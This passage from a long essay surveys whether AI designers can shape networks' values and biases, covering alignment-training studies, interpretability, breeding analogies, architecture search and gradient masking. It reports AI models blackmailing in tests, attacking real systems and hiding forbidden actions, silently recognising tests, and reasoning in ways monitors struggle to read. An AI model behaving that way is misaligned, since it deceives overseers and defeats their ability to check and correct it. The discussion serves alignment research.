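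Training on scenarios like the test improved the test results but not the results of a broader automated audit, in which the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic had trained two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on these scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods.

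Another method was to continue pretraining on artificial documents about the constitution and stories of AI characters behaving admirably. Neither mentioned the test scenarios, yet together they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But those rewards were for harmless behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the improvement would survive rewards that encourage cheating.

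Seven months later, in December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was less positive about alignment training in general. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most obvious kind of training carried over badly, but it suggests that the methods that worked in their experiments have not solved the problem in practice.

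Other recent results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing. All ten problems already had public tests, which gave the agents a score to improve.

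The starting weights also affect what a model learns from new training. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improved a model's behaviour broadly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with others. They suspect their training data were not good enough to improve the newer models, which also had less room for improvement.

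### Skills and values

When an intended skill is hard to accommodate, usually the network needs more examples, loses some other ability or reaches a lower score. Developers can see these problems because their tests, for example of medical reasoning, measure something close to what they want. Even if the skill is narrow, it is still useful within its range.

Values are hard to accommodate for a different reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned not to blackmail people in scenarios like its training data, which was a success by the measure used for skills. But the examples fit both a narrow rule, "don't sabotage a rival system in stories of this kind", and a broader one, "don't harm people to get what you want". A model can score well and still lack the value its developers intended if it is honest only in the situations they thought of. Which rule a model learns depends on its inductive bias, and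 by this stage much of that bias comes from pretraining. Explanations and varied situations probably help because they fit fewer of the narrow rules.

This also makes failure harder to detect. Once developers train on a test, a good score is no longer strong evidence of how the model behaves in other situations, which is why Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky. New tests help only until developers train on those too. Even direct questions can give inconsistent results. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think", and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

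## What it means for a trained network to be opaque

When developers can't tell from test scores whether a model has learned a narrow rule or a broad one, they could look for the rule inside the network. According to premise 3 of the sceptical argument, they would not find it, because designers cannot read the structure that training produces. But "opaque" may mean several things, and only some of them would stop a designer from deliberately shaping the system's architecture.

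### The procedure, the contents and the forecast

Developers understand the training procedure, since they wrote it. The code for a transformer, the loss and the weight updates fits on a few pages. People specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models.

The contents of a finished network are much harder to make out, even for someone who has every weight. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) trained a network with about 700 weights to reproduce an imaginary landscape with a peak, ripples and a crater. The landscape has a short formula made of cosines and exponentials, but the network builds its version from many flat pieces joined at the edges. Within each region *k* of its inputs, its output is

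*f*(*x*) = *A*ₖ*x* + *b*ₖ

Anyone with the weights can calculate *A*, *b* and the borders of every region, which together describe the network's behaviour completely. But they won't find the formula, because the network doesn't contain it. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often have a real but "fractured" understanding of their subject, which is reliable only in some areas and organised around variables other than the natural ones. If so, some of what designers hope to find in a network isn't there in the form they expect.

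Before a training run, developers have the code and the data but no weights to examine, so they must predict what abilities and dispositions will result. *Returning to ARC* (2026), an essay on alignment research, calls the available tools for controlling how models generalise "very crude".

Designers choose code and data before training, so their most direct obstacle is not knowing what training will produce. They can sometimes learn more about the result without interpreting the network's internals. For example, Han and colleagues chose a weight decay by trying several values, and Long and Paulo predicted changes in a model's favourite animal from its gradients.

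Examining a network's internals can still improve such predictions, as it did for Yildirim's spherical transformer. Developers who don't know how one training stage changed a network will also find it harder to predict the effects of the next.

### Can a genome point to a concept?

A genome has to contain instructions for a brain that does not exist yet. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that genes therefore cannot directly build in values about things that people have to learn to recognise. The argument has three premises:

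1. People acquire abstract concepts, such as death or cheating, by learning.
2. Genes cannot "know" in advance where in a brain such a concept will form, or what pattern of activity will stand for it.
3. An inborn circuit can respond directly to a concept only if it connects to the place where the brain represents it.

If these are true, no gene can specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. Genes can still specify circuits for signals that arrive at a predictable place, such as those that enter the brain from the eye along known nerves, so an inborn detector for cute faces is possible. Turner concludes that genes shape values mainly through simpler machinery, such as reward circuits and settings that control how the brain learns. He puts the chance that genes can directly address several interesting mental events at about 3%.

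Suppose engineers want an AI system to value trees. Before training, they might try to write a program that counts the trees in the system's model of the world, but they don't yet know which part of the network will represent trees. Their code can refer to the pixels of an image or the tokens of a text, because they decide where those enter the network.

The second premise has some support. People who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the brain, so a circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would probably miss it in them. Yet they care about others too. Artificial networks also vary. In Fittschen and colleagues' experiments, induction heads formed in different places, but their locations were much more predictable when training began from a donor network. The second premise is therefore weaker for engineers who reuse trained weights.

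Turner's argument is compatible with evidence from behaviour genetics that psychological traits are heritable. Genes account for some of the differences between people in practically every psychological trait that researchers can measure reliably, which suggests that genes influence values more than Turner allows. But a trait can be heritable without having its own circuit. Genes for height affect how well people play basketball, and genes that increase curiosity may affect how long people stay in education, although no gene is specifically for basketball or schooling. Heritability also shows that coarse settings can have fairly consistent effects on specific outcomes, which is encouraging for designers.

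Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, replies that inborn signals can still attach to learned concepts indirectly. For example, genes can specify a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue. A child who eats cake learns to predict this signal from the sight of cake, and later from an invitation to a birthday party. The party becomes attractive even though no gene specifies where the brain stores that concept. Imprinting also relies on a rough signal. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees and keeps following it, and this is usually its mother but can be a person.

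Developers rely on indirect signals when they reward a model for good answers. They don't need to know where the model represents honesty, but the reward may strengthen anything that reliably leads to a high score, including a habit of only seeming honest. The narrow lesson Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned about blackmail resembles the gosling's mistake, since in both cases a signal that usually identifies the right thing identified something else.

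Once a network has formed a concept, engineers can search its weights and activity for it, then write code that refers to what they find, which genes cannot do. Turner's argument therefore applies mostly to code written before training. Evolution has a different advantage, because it could select what worked from an enormous number of genomes.

### How much a short recipe can specify

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador also compares genomes with AI systems, but stresses how much a genome can build in. His *Critique of Pure Learning* compares the information in a genome with the information needed to list a brain's connections. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds. Each letter takes 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, and a list of connections would have to identify a neuron for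 every synapse.

| | Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | about 10¹¹ |
| Synapses | about 7,000 | about 10¹⁴ |
| Bits needed to list the connections | about 58,000 | about 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Bits in the genome | about 10⁸ | about 6 × 10⁹ |

The worm's genome has ample room to list every connection. The human genome is too small to do this for the human brain by a factor of more than half a million. Even if all of it described the brain, each bit would have to cover about 17,000 synapses. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for wiring, and Zador argues that these rules contribute much more to animal behavior than learning does. Beavers build dams without learning how from their parents. Two species of mouse dig different burrows, and raising mice with foster parents of the other species showed that the difference is genetic.

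This is compatible with Turner's argument if burrowing depends on signals that genes can locate, such as those for touch and movement. That seems plausible for burrowing, but less so for a value such as fairness.

Zador and Alex Koulakov built an artificial version of this bottleneck, in which a small network stands in for the genome. It takes the binary labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the weight of the connection between them. The researchers train the large network on a task, fit the small network to the resulting weights, use it to generate new starting weights for the large network, and repeat. For the video game Beam Rider, a small network with 9,994 weights generated 3,295,915 weights for the larger one, about 330 times as many. The generated networks played well from the first few games, and still performed well at compression as high as 3,600 times.

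*Why AI needs a genome*, from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, describes an experiment in which Nikhil Bhattasali gave a simulated worm part of the real worm's wiring diagram, about two dozen neurons. The simulated worm learned to swim much faster than it did without the diagram. Copying the wiring was useful even though nobody had designed it.

So a short recipe can specify quite particular abilities, but that doesn't mean we can identify them by reading the recipe. Nobody can tell what burrow a mouse will dig by reading its DNA. A language model's recipe is also longer than its code suggests, because it includes trillions of tokens of text. Most of what the weights store comes from that text.

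### Was opacity avoidable?

Some researchers blame opacity on the way the field chose to build AI. They credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with the view that engineers make complex products safe by restricting how they build them. Programmers who follow disciplined patterns in a suitable formal language can often prove that their software is secure, but they will probably fail to prove even simple things about an unfamiliar program downloaded from the internet. On this view, it is a mistake to train a network with few restrictions and inspect it later.

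Critics reply that any system that knew as much about the world as a trained network does would be equally hard to read. It would have to store the fact that tyres are usually black, along with perhaps a billion others. Programmers cannot write all of these by hand. Cyc, a long-running project that tried to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, fell far behind systems that learn. If a learning algorithm supplies the facts instead, people will not have read them, however elegant the algorithm is.

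This reply shows that a capable system must be large, but not that it must be disorganised. A library holds more than anyone can read, but its catalogue lets people find any book. A learning algorithm might similarly store its concepts in a known format, so that people could look up any one of them. Another proposal would separate the system's goals from its knowledge, which standard language models do not do, and require only the goals to be readable. But a goal about trees has to refer to the system's concept of a tree, so designers would still need to find that concept.

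Some people cite a 2006 theorem as evidence that opacity was inevitable. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asks how simple a very general learner could be. The theorem concerns endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. A sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor guesses each digit from the ones before it, and it has learned the sequence once it never makes another mistake. Legg allows it unlimited data, memory and computing time.

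Every predictor *p* fails on some sequence. To produce one, a program can run *p*, see which digit it predicts next, output the other digit and repeat. This program needs only a copy of *p* and a few fixed instructions, so for some constant *c*

*K*(contrary sequence) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *c*

Now suppose *p* can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n*. It cannot learn the contrary sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than *n*. It follows that

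*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*

A predictor that can learn every sequence that a million-bit program could generate must be about a million bits long. Legg also proves that for predictors beyond some level of power, no proof can establish that a given predictor is that powerful, even when it is. For reasonable choices of mathematical system, this limit begins at a complexity of around 1,000 bits.

The word "every" is essential because a simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a predictor that looks for repetition will eventually learn an endlessly repeated string of a million random digits, because it can take the digits from the data. The theorem sets a minimum on how complex a fully general learner must be before it sees any data, whereas most of the complexity in a trained network's weights comes from data.

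The sequences that can only be predicted by complex predictors are also extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program computes the *n*th digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once *n* is large enough. This predictor tries all possible programs, so it would be far too slow to use in practice. But if the regularities of the real world are reasonably quick to compute, the theorem does not imply that learning them takes a complex algorithm.

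Complexity is also different from opacity. A telephone directory is long, but anyone can read it. The Collatz rule is short: halve a number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one, and repeat. Yet mathematicians have spent decades trying to prove that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Legg's theorem is a good reason not to expect a simple learner that can handle everything, but it leaves open whether engineers could have built today's abilities in a more readable form. Researchers have trained small language models in which most weights are zero, which makes their circuits easier to follow, but these models perform worse.

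### What researchers can read in late 2026

Interpretability researchers often start with neurons, the individual units in a network's MLP layers. Many neurons are hard to label because they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses more hopeful recent results from the company Goodfire on mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP layer into many small networks and use only a few of them for each token. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons in these models had a single identifiable role, and automatically written descriptions helped predict when they would respond. It is unclear whether these results apply to the leading companies' models, whose architectures are secret.

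Researchers can also translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. The method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of a language model. One learns to turn a list of numbers from the residual stream into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Both improve through reinforcement learning, which rewards accurate reconstruction.

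A description that carries enough information to rebuild the numbers should reflect what they represent. But training doesn't require the description to be true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked important findings with other methods. They used the technique before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised it was being tested, although its answers did not mention this. This matters to anyone who relies on test scores, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

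The Jacobian lens is a method for finding concepts in a model's intermediate layers, such as "Texas" in Amodei's example about Dallas. It averages measurements from many positions in text, some of which are mostly noise. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved version that groups similar activity, measures each group separately and largely discards the groups that give poor results. In preliminary tests, this version found the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions.

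A plausible interpretation of a trained network can be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. With 10,000 comparisons and a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm in each, a researcher should expect about ten false alarms.

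Several widely used interpretability methods can also produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates, state how uncertain each explanation is, and test it against others that might fit the same evidence.

Correct explanations may also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces a single token, while planning and deception can extend over thousands of tokens. When researchers find a component that contributes to a behaviour, other components may contribute too, and may take over if researchers disable the first. Finding where a model stores a fact or behaviour therefore does not guarantee that editing that place will change it.

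Many methods study a simpler substitute network trained to imitate the original's internal activity. The substitute can give the same outputs as the original by different computations, so the original may contain a circuit for deception even if researchers find none in the substitute. This is a serious gap for safety, because one of the main things people want from interpretability is proof that a model lacks an ability, which behavioural tests cannot provide.

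Two leading interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text works well enough that Anthropic uses it to monitor deployed models. The team does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defence.

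The need for such monitors is growing. Developers have relied heavily on a model's written reasoning to see how it reaches an answer, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers may learn to read more of a network's internal activity while networks also do more of their reasoning internally.

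How opaque a network is depends on what someone wants to know about it. In late 2026, researchers can often identify a concept that is active at a given moment, and sometimes trace the circuit behind a single answer. They cannot list everything a large model has learned or show that it has no tendency to deceive. Premise 3 is therefore false if it means that designers can read nothing in a trained network, but true if it means that they lack the complete account they would need to rule out unwanted contents. Before a planned training run, designers can read only earlier networks, which helps to the extent that the new one turns out to be similar.

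## Shaping a network without seeing inside it

People bred heavier cattle and faster horses for centuries before anyone knew what a gene was. They measured their animals, let the best ones reproduce, and repeated this with the offspring. Breeding is the most familiar reason to doubt premise 4 of the sceptical argument, which is that nobody can deliberately fit a structure to a purpose if they cannot read the structure.

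### What a breeder controls

Breeders can even predict their results, using a formula known as the breeder's equation:

change in the next generation = heritability × (average of the chosen parents − average of the whole flock)

Heritability here is the share of the variation in a trait that parents reliably pass on. Suppose the chickens in a flock average 2 kg, the chosen parents average 2.5 kg, and the heritability of weight is 0.4. The next generation should average about 2.2 kg. Breeders estimate heritability by comparing relatives, so they don't need to identify any genes.

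Breeders act deliberately if that means choosing a goal and reaching it reliably, but they often don't know what else will change. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) reports that breeding goals focused on growth neglected fertility, health and welfare, and that farmers now cull animals early because of infertility, lameness and udder infections. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* cites a meta-analysis which found that selecting poultry for fast growth strongly weakened their immune function. Selection sometimes makes the product worse too. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* describes how the muscle changes that made pigs leaner also led to pale, soft meat.

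A longer version of the equation predicts how selection for one trait will change another, but only if the breeder has measured both. *Research in Reproduction* calls for breeding programmes that weigh several traits, because cows bred for high milk yields have become relatively infertile.

### Searching for an architecture

Neural architecture search applies a similar kind of selection to a network's written architecture, whose effects are hard to predict even for people who can read the code. One round of the search has four steps:

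1. A program proposes a design.
2. It trains a small network with that design from random weights.
3. It scores the trained network on data held back from training.
4. It uses the score to decide what to propose next.

Early systems chose from a menu of operations and connections that people had written. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared such systems with random choice. Picking designs at random and ending the training of poor ones early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on two standard tests, one with text and one with images. Much of the early success may therefore have come from having a good menu and trying many designs.

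Language models have since removed the need for a menu, because they can write new designs as code. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a simple version by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent edits the training code, runs it for five minutes, reads a single score, and either keeps the change or undoes it.

A much larger system, ASI-Arch, searched for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, which saves computation but can lose information. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, gave ASI-Arch summaries of about 100 research papers and an existing design, DeltaNet, to improve on. The search took about 20,000 hours of graphics processor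 time.

| Stage | Weights | Training tokens | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 beat the existing designs |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | all 5 beat DeltaNet on average |

The best finalist scored 0.97 percentage points higher than DeltaNet on average, while Mamba2, a strong design by human researchers, scored 0.34 points higher. The weakest finalist gained 0.07 points. On the tests that had guided the search, the five finalists gained 0.77 points on average, but on six new tests they gained 0.29.

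The breeder's equation helps explain this kind of shrinkage. A candidate's score reflects both real quality and luck on particular tests, so a search that keeps the highest scorers selects partly for luck. If real quality accounts for 40% of the variation in scores, designs that beat the average candidate by one point should beat it by about 0.4 points on new tests.

The finalists also needed 42% to 99% more memory than DeltaNet and trained 18% to 32% more slowly. An AI judge had scored each design on qualities such as efficiency and elegance, but the score did not include measured memory use.

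Xu and colleagues foresaw one way a bad design could score well. If information from later tokens leaks back to earlier positions, the network has access to the token it is supposed to predict, and its loss becomes very low. They therefore discarded any design whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, and later checked that changing the end of a text did not affect how the network processed the beginning.

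### A team of AI researchers

By late 2026, far fewer trials could produce a useful design. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of 16 agents, all copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with a written profile of a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. In each round, the system selected one agent, favouring those whose ideas had recently worked but also giving chances to those with few attempts. This agent proposed a change and revised it after two reviewers had checked it. Another agent wrote the code and trained a network with 150 million weights. The first agent then recorded what it had learned and shared general lessons with the team.

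The team trained 63 candidates in 80 rounds. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory to an existing design, Gated DeltaNet-2. The original memory returns different information for different queries, while the new one always returns the same general context. An earlier version corrected the original memory before the new one. That order improved perplexity but hurt common-sense reasoning and retrieval, so another agent reversed it.

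The profiles seemed to help. Without them, the search stopped improving after round 22, and its best design had about half the winner's overall gain. But this comparison is based on only one search with profiles and one without.

### When small trials mislead

Searches use small networks because large ones cost too much to train thousands of times. Researchers often assume that a design's loss falls smoothly as the network grows:

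loss = floor + *a* × (number of weights)⁻ᵇ

Designers can fit *a*, *b* and the floor to a few small networks and extend the curve. The ranking of two designs changes wherever their curves cross. Suppose that at 20 million weights design A is 1.00 above the floor and design B is 1.05 above it. If every tenfold increase in size cuts A's excess by 20% and B's by 25%, B overtakes A at about 114 million weights. A search at 20 million weights would have selected A.

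Xu and colleagues retested the designs that passed their earlier tests at larger sizes, and Liu and colleagues scaled up their best design. Retesting reveals designs that stop working at scale, but it misses any that work only at scale, because the search has already rejected them. More data can also change a ranking. Vision transformers caught up with convolutional networks only on larger sets of images, so a search restricted to a small set would probably have rejected them.

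Liu and colleagues also trained three existing designs at both sizes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on common-sense questions and on finding a piece of information hidden in a long text.

| Design | Common sense, 150 million weights | Common sense, 1.3 billion | Retrieval, 150 million | Retrieval, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 42.9 | 53.7 | 16.9 | 55.0 |
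| Kimi Delta Attention | 41.9 | 53.9 | 22.0 | 59.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 43.6 | 52.7 | 25.8 | 66.9 |
| Context-First DeltaNet | 43.3 | 54.5 | 29.8 | 67.3 |

On common sense, Gated DeltaNet-2 went from best to worst. The small networks' scores differed by less than two points, so their order may have been partly chance. Perplexity averages over far more predictions, and its ranking hardly changed between the two sizes. The retrieval ranking stayed the same, but the winner's lead over Gated DeltaNet-2 shrank from 4 points to 0.4.

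That lead had looked much larger during the search, when the agents used a quicker retrieval test. This test gave the network the correct answer so far at each step instead of making it write the whole answer itself. The winner scored 50.0% on it, against 28.9% for Gated DeltaNet-2.

Liu and colleagues then ran a second search that rewarded only lower perplexity on two collections of text. The winning design cut perplexity on one of them from 54.7 to 46.4, further than the original winner had, but its common-sense score was 42.3%, lower than the score of the design it was supposed to improve. Like the dairy farmers, the agents improved the measure they were selecting for while another got worse.

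### Writing a bias as a generator of tasks

Designers can also keep the architecture unchanged and write a program that generates training tasks. The program expresses the inductive bias they want, and training has to find weights that produce that bias. The most successful example is TabPFN, a transformer that fills in missing answers in tables. For instance, it can predict which new patients in a table have a disease, based on the patients whose diagnoses are known.

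Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained TabPFN on about 100 million artificial tables. Their generator makes each table as follows:

1. It picks the number of rows and columns and the level of difficulty.
2. It draws a random diagram of causes and effects, with arrows from each quantity to those it influences.
3. For each row, it feeds random numbers into the start of the diagram and passes them along the arrows. Each arrow applies some function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds noise.
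4. It uses some points in the diagram as the table's columns and another as the answer, then distorts or removes some values, as happens in real data.

During training, the transformer receives each table with some of the answers hidden and learns to predict them. Its weights then stay fixed. It processes a real table in a single pass, using the rows with known answers to predict the others.

This procedure turns the generator into a Bayesian prior. The ideal prediction for a hidden answer *y*, in a row with values *x*, is

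*p*(*y* | *x*, table) = sum over all processes φ of *p*(*y* | *x*, φ) × *p*(φ | table)

where φ is a process that could have produced the table. For example, suppose the generator uses rule A for 80% of its tables and rule B for 20%, and that the visible rows have a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.9 under B. The odds of A to B are then 0.8 × 0.1 to 0.2 × 0.9, or 8 to 18, so B produced 69% of the generated tables that look like this. If the rules disagree about the hidden answer, a network gets the lowest average loss by giving B's answer a probability of 69%. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, or find out how the network approximates it.

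Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. On the 29 classification datasets, they scaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, averaged 0.752. With tuning, they averaged 0.952 and 0.822. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest older methods that had been tuned for four hours, though training TabPFN beforehand had taken two weeks on eight graphics cards.

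The developers can also edit the generator when they find a weakness. Earlier versions struggled with very wide tables, with columns that have many categories, and with new groups, such as patients from a hospital that does not appear in the known rows. For *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs changed the generator to make more realistic tables of these kinds. The new version did better on all of them and ranked first among 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark. On a broader benchmark, carefully tuned conventional networks still did best on the largest tables, on tables with new groups, and on tables that require predicting later cases from earlier ones.

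The generator can't be credited with all of the improvement, because Prior Labs also doubled the network's width and changed how it encodes each cell. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) notes the same difficulty with the second version of TabPFN. Independent tests may be less favourable. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found no general advantage over older methods on medical data.

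*Seldon TFM family* (2026) explains that a model like this works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles the artificial ones. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) concludes that no single generator is likely to cover the variety of real tables. In *Real-TabPFN* (2025), further training on real tables improved TabPFN's predictions on 29 small datasets. So the real tables contained useful regularities that the designers had left out of their generator, possibly without knowing what they were.

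### Distilling a prior over languages

Researchers have tried to give networks a bias about language in a similar way. Some Bayesian programs can learn the rule of a simple artificial language from ten or fewer examples, but they are too slow for real text. Neural networks can handle real text but usually need many more examples. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to give a neural network the Bayesian programs' ability to learn from few examples.

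They wrote a program that generates artificial languages from a few building blocks, such as "one or more copies of". Languages that need fewer blocks come up more often, which expresses a preference for simple rules. An LSTM, an older kind of network, then practised learning these languages. For each one, the researchers trained a copy of the network on some strings, tested the copy on others, and adjusted the original so that its next copy would learn better:

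copy = original − step × slope of the loss on the training strings

new original = original − step × slope of the copy's loss on the test strings

Unlike training on formal languages before ordinary pretraining, this method rewards a starting point for how well the network learns from it rather than how well the network already performs.

On 56 new artificial languages, the network learned from few examples almost as well as the Bayesian program, while a standard LSTM needed about ten times as many. The network took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian program took up to seven days. After training on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, the network had a perplexity of 19.67, against 19.75 for a standard LSTM. The gain was larger for a small network trained on a thirty-second of the data (51.2 against 57.4), as we'd expect if a good prior saves a fixed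 amount of evidence. The network was also better than the standard LSTM at long chains of phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

The network clearly gained something, but it may not have been the preference McCoy and Griffiths specified. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) repeated the procedure with 5,000 languages. Varying whether simple or complex languages came up more often made no real difference to later learning. Practice on a single language could help as much as practice on all 5,000 if that language required counting, as one with strings like "aabbcc" and "aaabbbccc" does. A related type of network that cannot count gained nothing. Goodale and colleagues conclude that the LSTMs acquired useful mechanisms such as counters, though they did not look for counters inside the networks.

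In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object that no prior was installed, because the later training minimises the ordinary loss and only the starting weights differ. This objection matters less for designers, since starting weights can favour one generalisation over another without being a Bayesian prior. Their experiments are more damaging, because training the network for longer on each language made its predictions for new strings worse, while a true Bayesian learner should resist such overfitting.

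They also showed that the original score had hidden a failure. In one language, every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After 1,000 examples, with at most 16 a's each, the network had a perfect score. But it could predict where a string should end only up to 38 a's. It had learned something that worked well beyond its examples, but not the rule its designers had in mind, which the Bayesian program had learned for any length. The score missed this because it considered only the 25 most frequent strings, which here are those with 1 to 25 a's. Each extra pair of letters has a probability of two thirds, so longer strings make up (2/3)²⁵, or about 0.004%, of the language.

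### Contents without a good test

Premise 4 is too strong. Designers can fit a network to a purpose without reading it if they can measure how well it serves that purpose. They did this with TabPFN, with the new forms of linear attention, and when they chose weight decay by trying several values. But selection fits a network to the measurement, and the failures above occurred where the measurement didn't match the purpose.

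Designers can often repair such a gap if they have a test that can expose it. Liu and colleagues rewarded retrieval and common sense as well as perplexity, and Prior Labs added new kinds of tables. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, counts efficiency gains only if the model maintains a required level of quality.

Values are harder to shape this way. The generators for tables and artificial languages supply the correct answer with each task, but nobody can write a program that generates every kind of situation in which honesty matters and computes the honest response. Perhaps the closest equivalent is Anthropic's set of training conversations about ethical dilemmas. Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution, so they can be only as reliable as Claude's judgement.

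Selection also can't separate networks that get the same score. Suppose one network is honest and another is honest only when it recognises a test. If both pass every test, selection is no more likely to keep the honest one, and if the other is slightly better at another task that counts towards the score, selection will favour it. Unlike a farmer, who can eventually see that a cow is lame, developers may see no sign that a network behaves well only when it recognises a test. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised tests without mentioning it.

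## Building a network so that its contents can be placed or read

Designers who use search and selection judge a network by its scores and accept whatever internal organisation produces them. Designers can also constrain training so that the learned structure takes a form they chose in advance. They might reserve part of the network for one subject, so that they know where the network stores what it learns about that subject and can remove it. Or they might force most of the weights to be zero, so that people can follow the few connections that remain.

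### Reserving part of a network

Developers who don't want a model to help with biological weapons can filter dangerous texts out of the pretraining data. This requires accurate labels for an enormous amount of text, and classifiers that take little compute make many mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of texts on hazardous biology. Only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, and using it would remove over 8% of the training data.

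Their alternative, selective gradient masking, keeps all the data but controls which weights each text can update. It is a form of gradient routing, a 2024 idea. Before training, designers reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. They also sort the texts into three groups, and the training program treats each group differently.

| Text | What the network predicts with | What training changes |
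|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All weights | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | All weights except the reserved ones, which count as zero | The other weights only |
| Unlabelled | All weights | All weights |

For a text on the unwanted subject, the program calculates the gradient for every weight, then replaces it with zero outside the reserved part. After training, developers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. The rest of the network was already trained to work without them on the texts in the second group.

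In their first test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. In each layer, they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons for Spanish. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled to imitate labelling errors. With 1% unlabelled, the model ended up almost as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen any. A filter that missed the same 1% was much less effective at removing Spanish. Masking made the model slightly worse at English, at about the level the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

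They measured how much Spanish escaped into the rest of the network:
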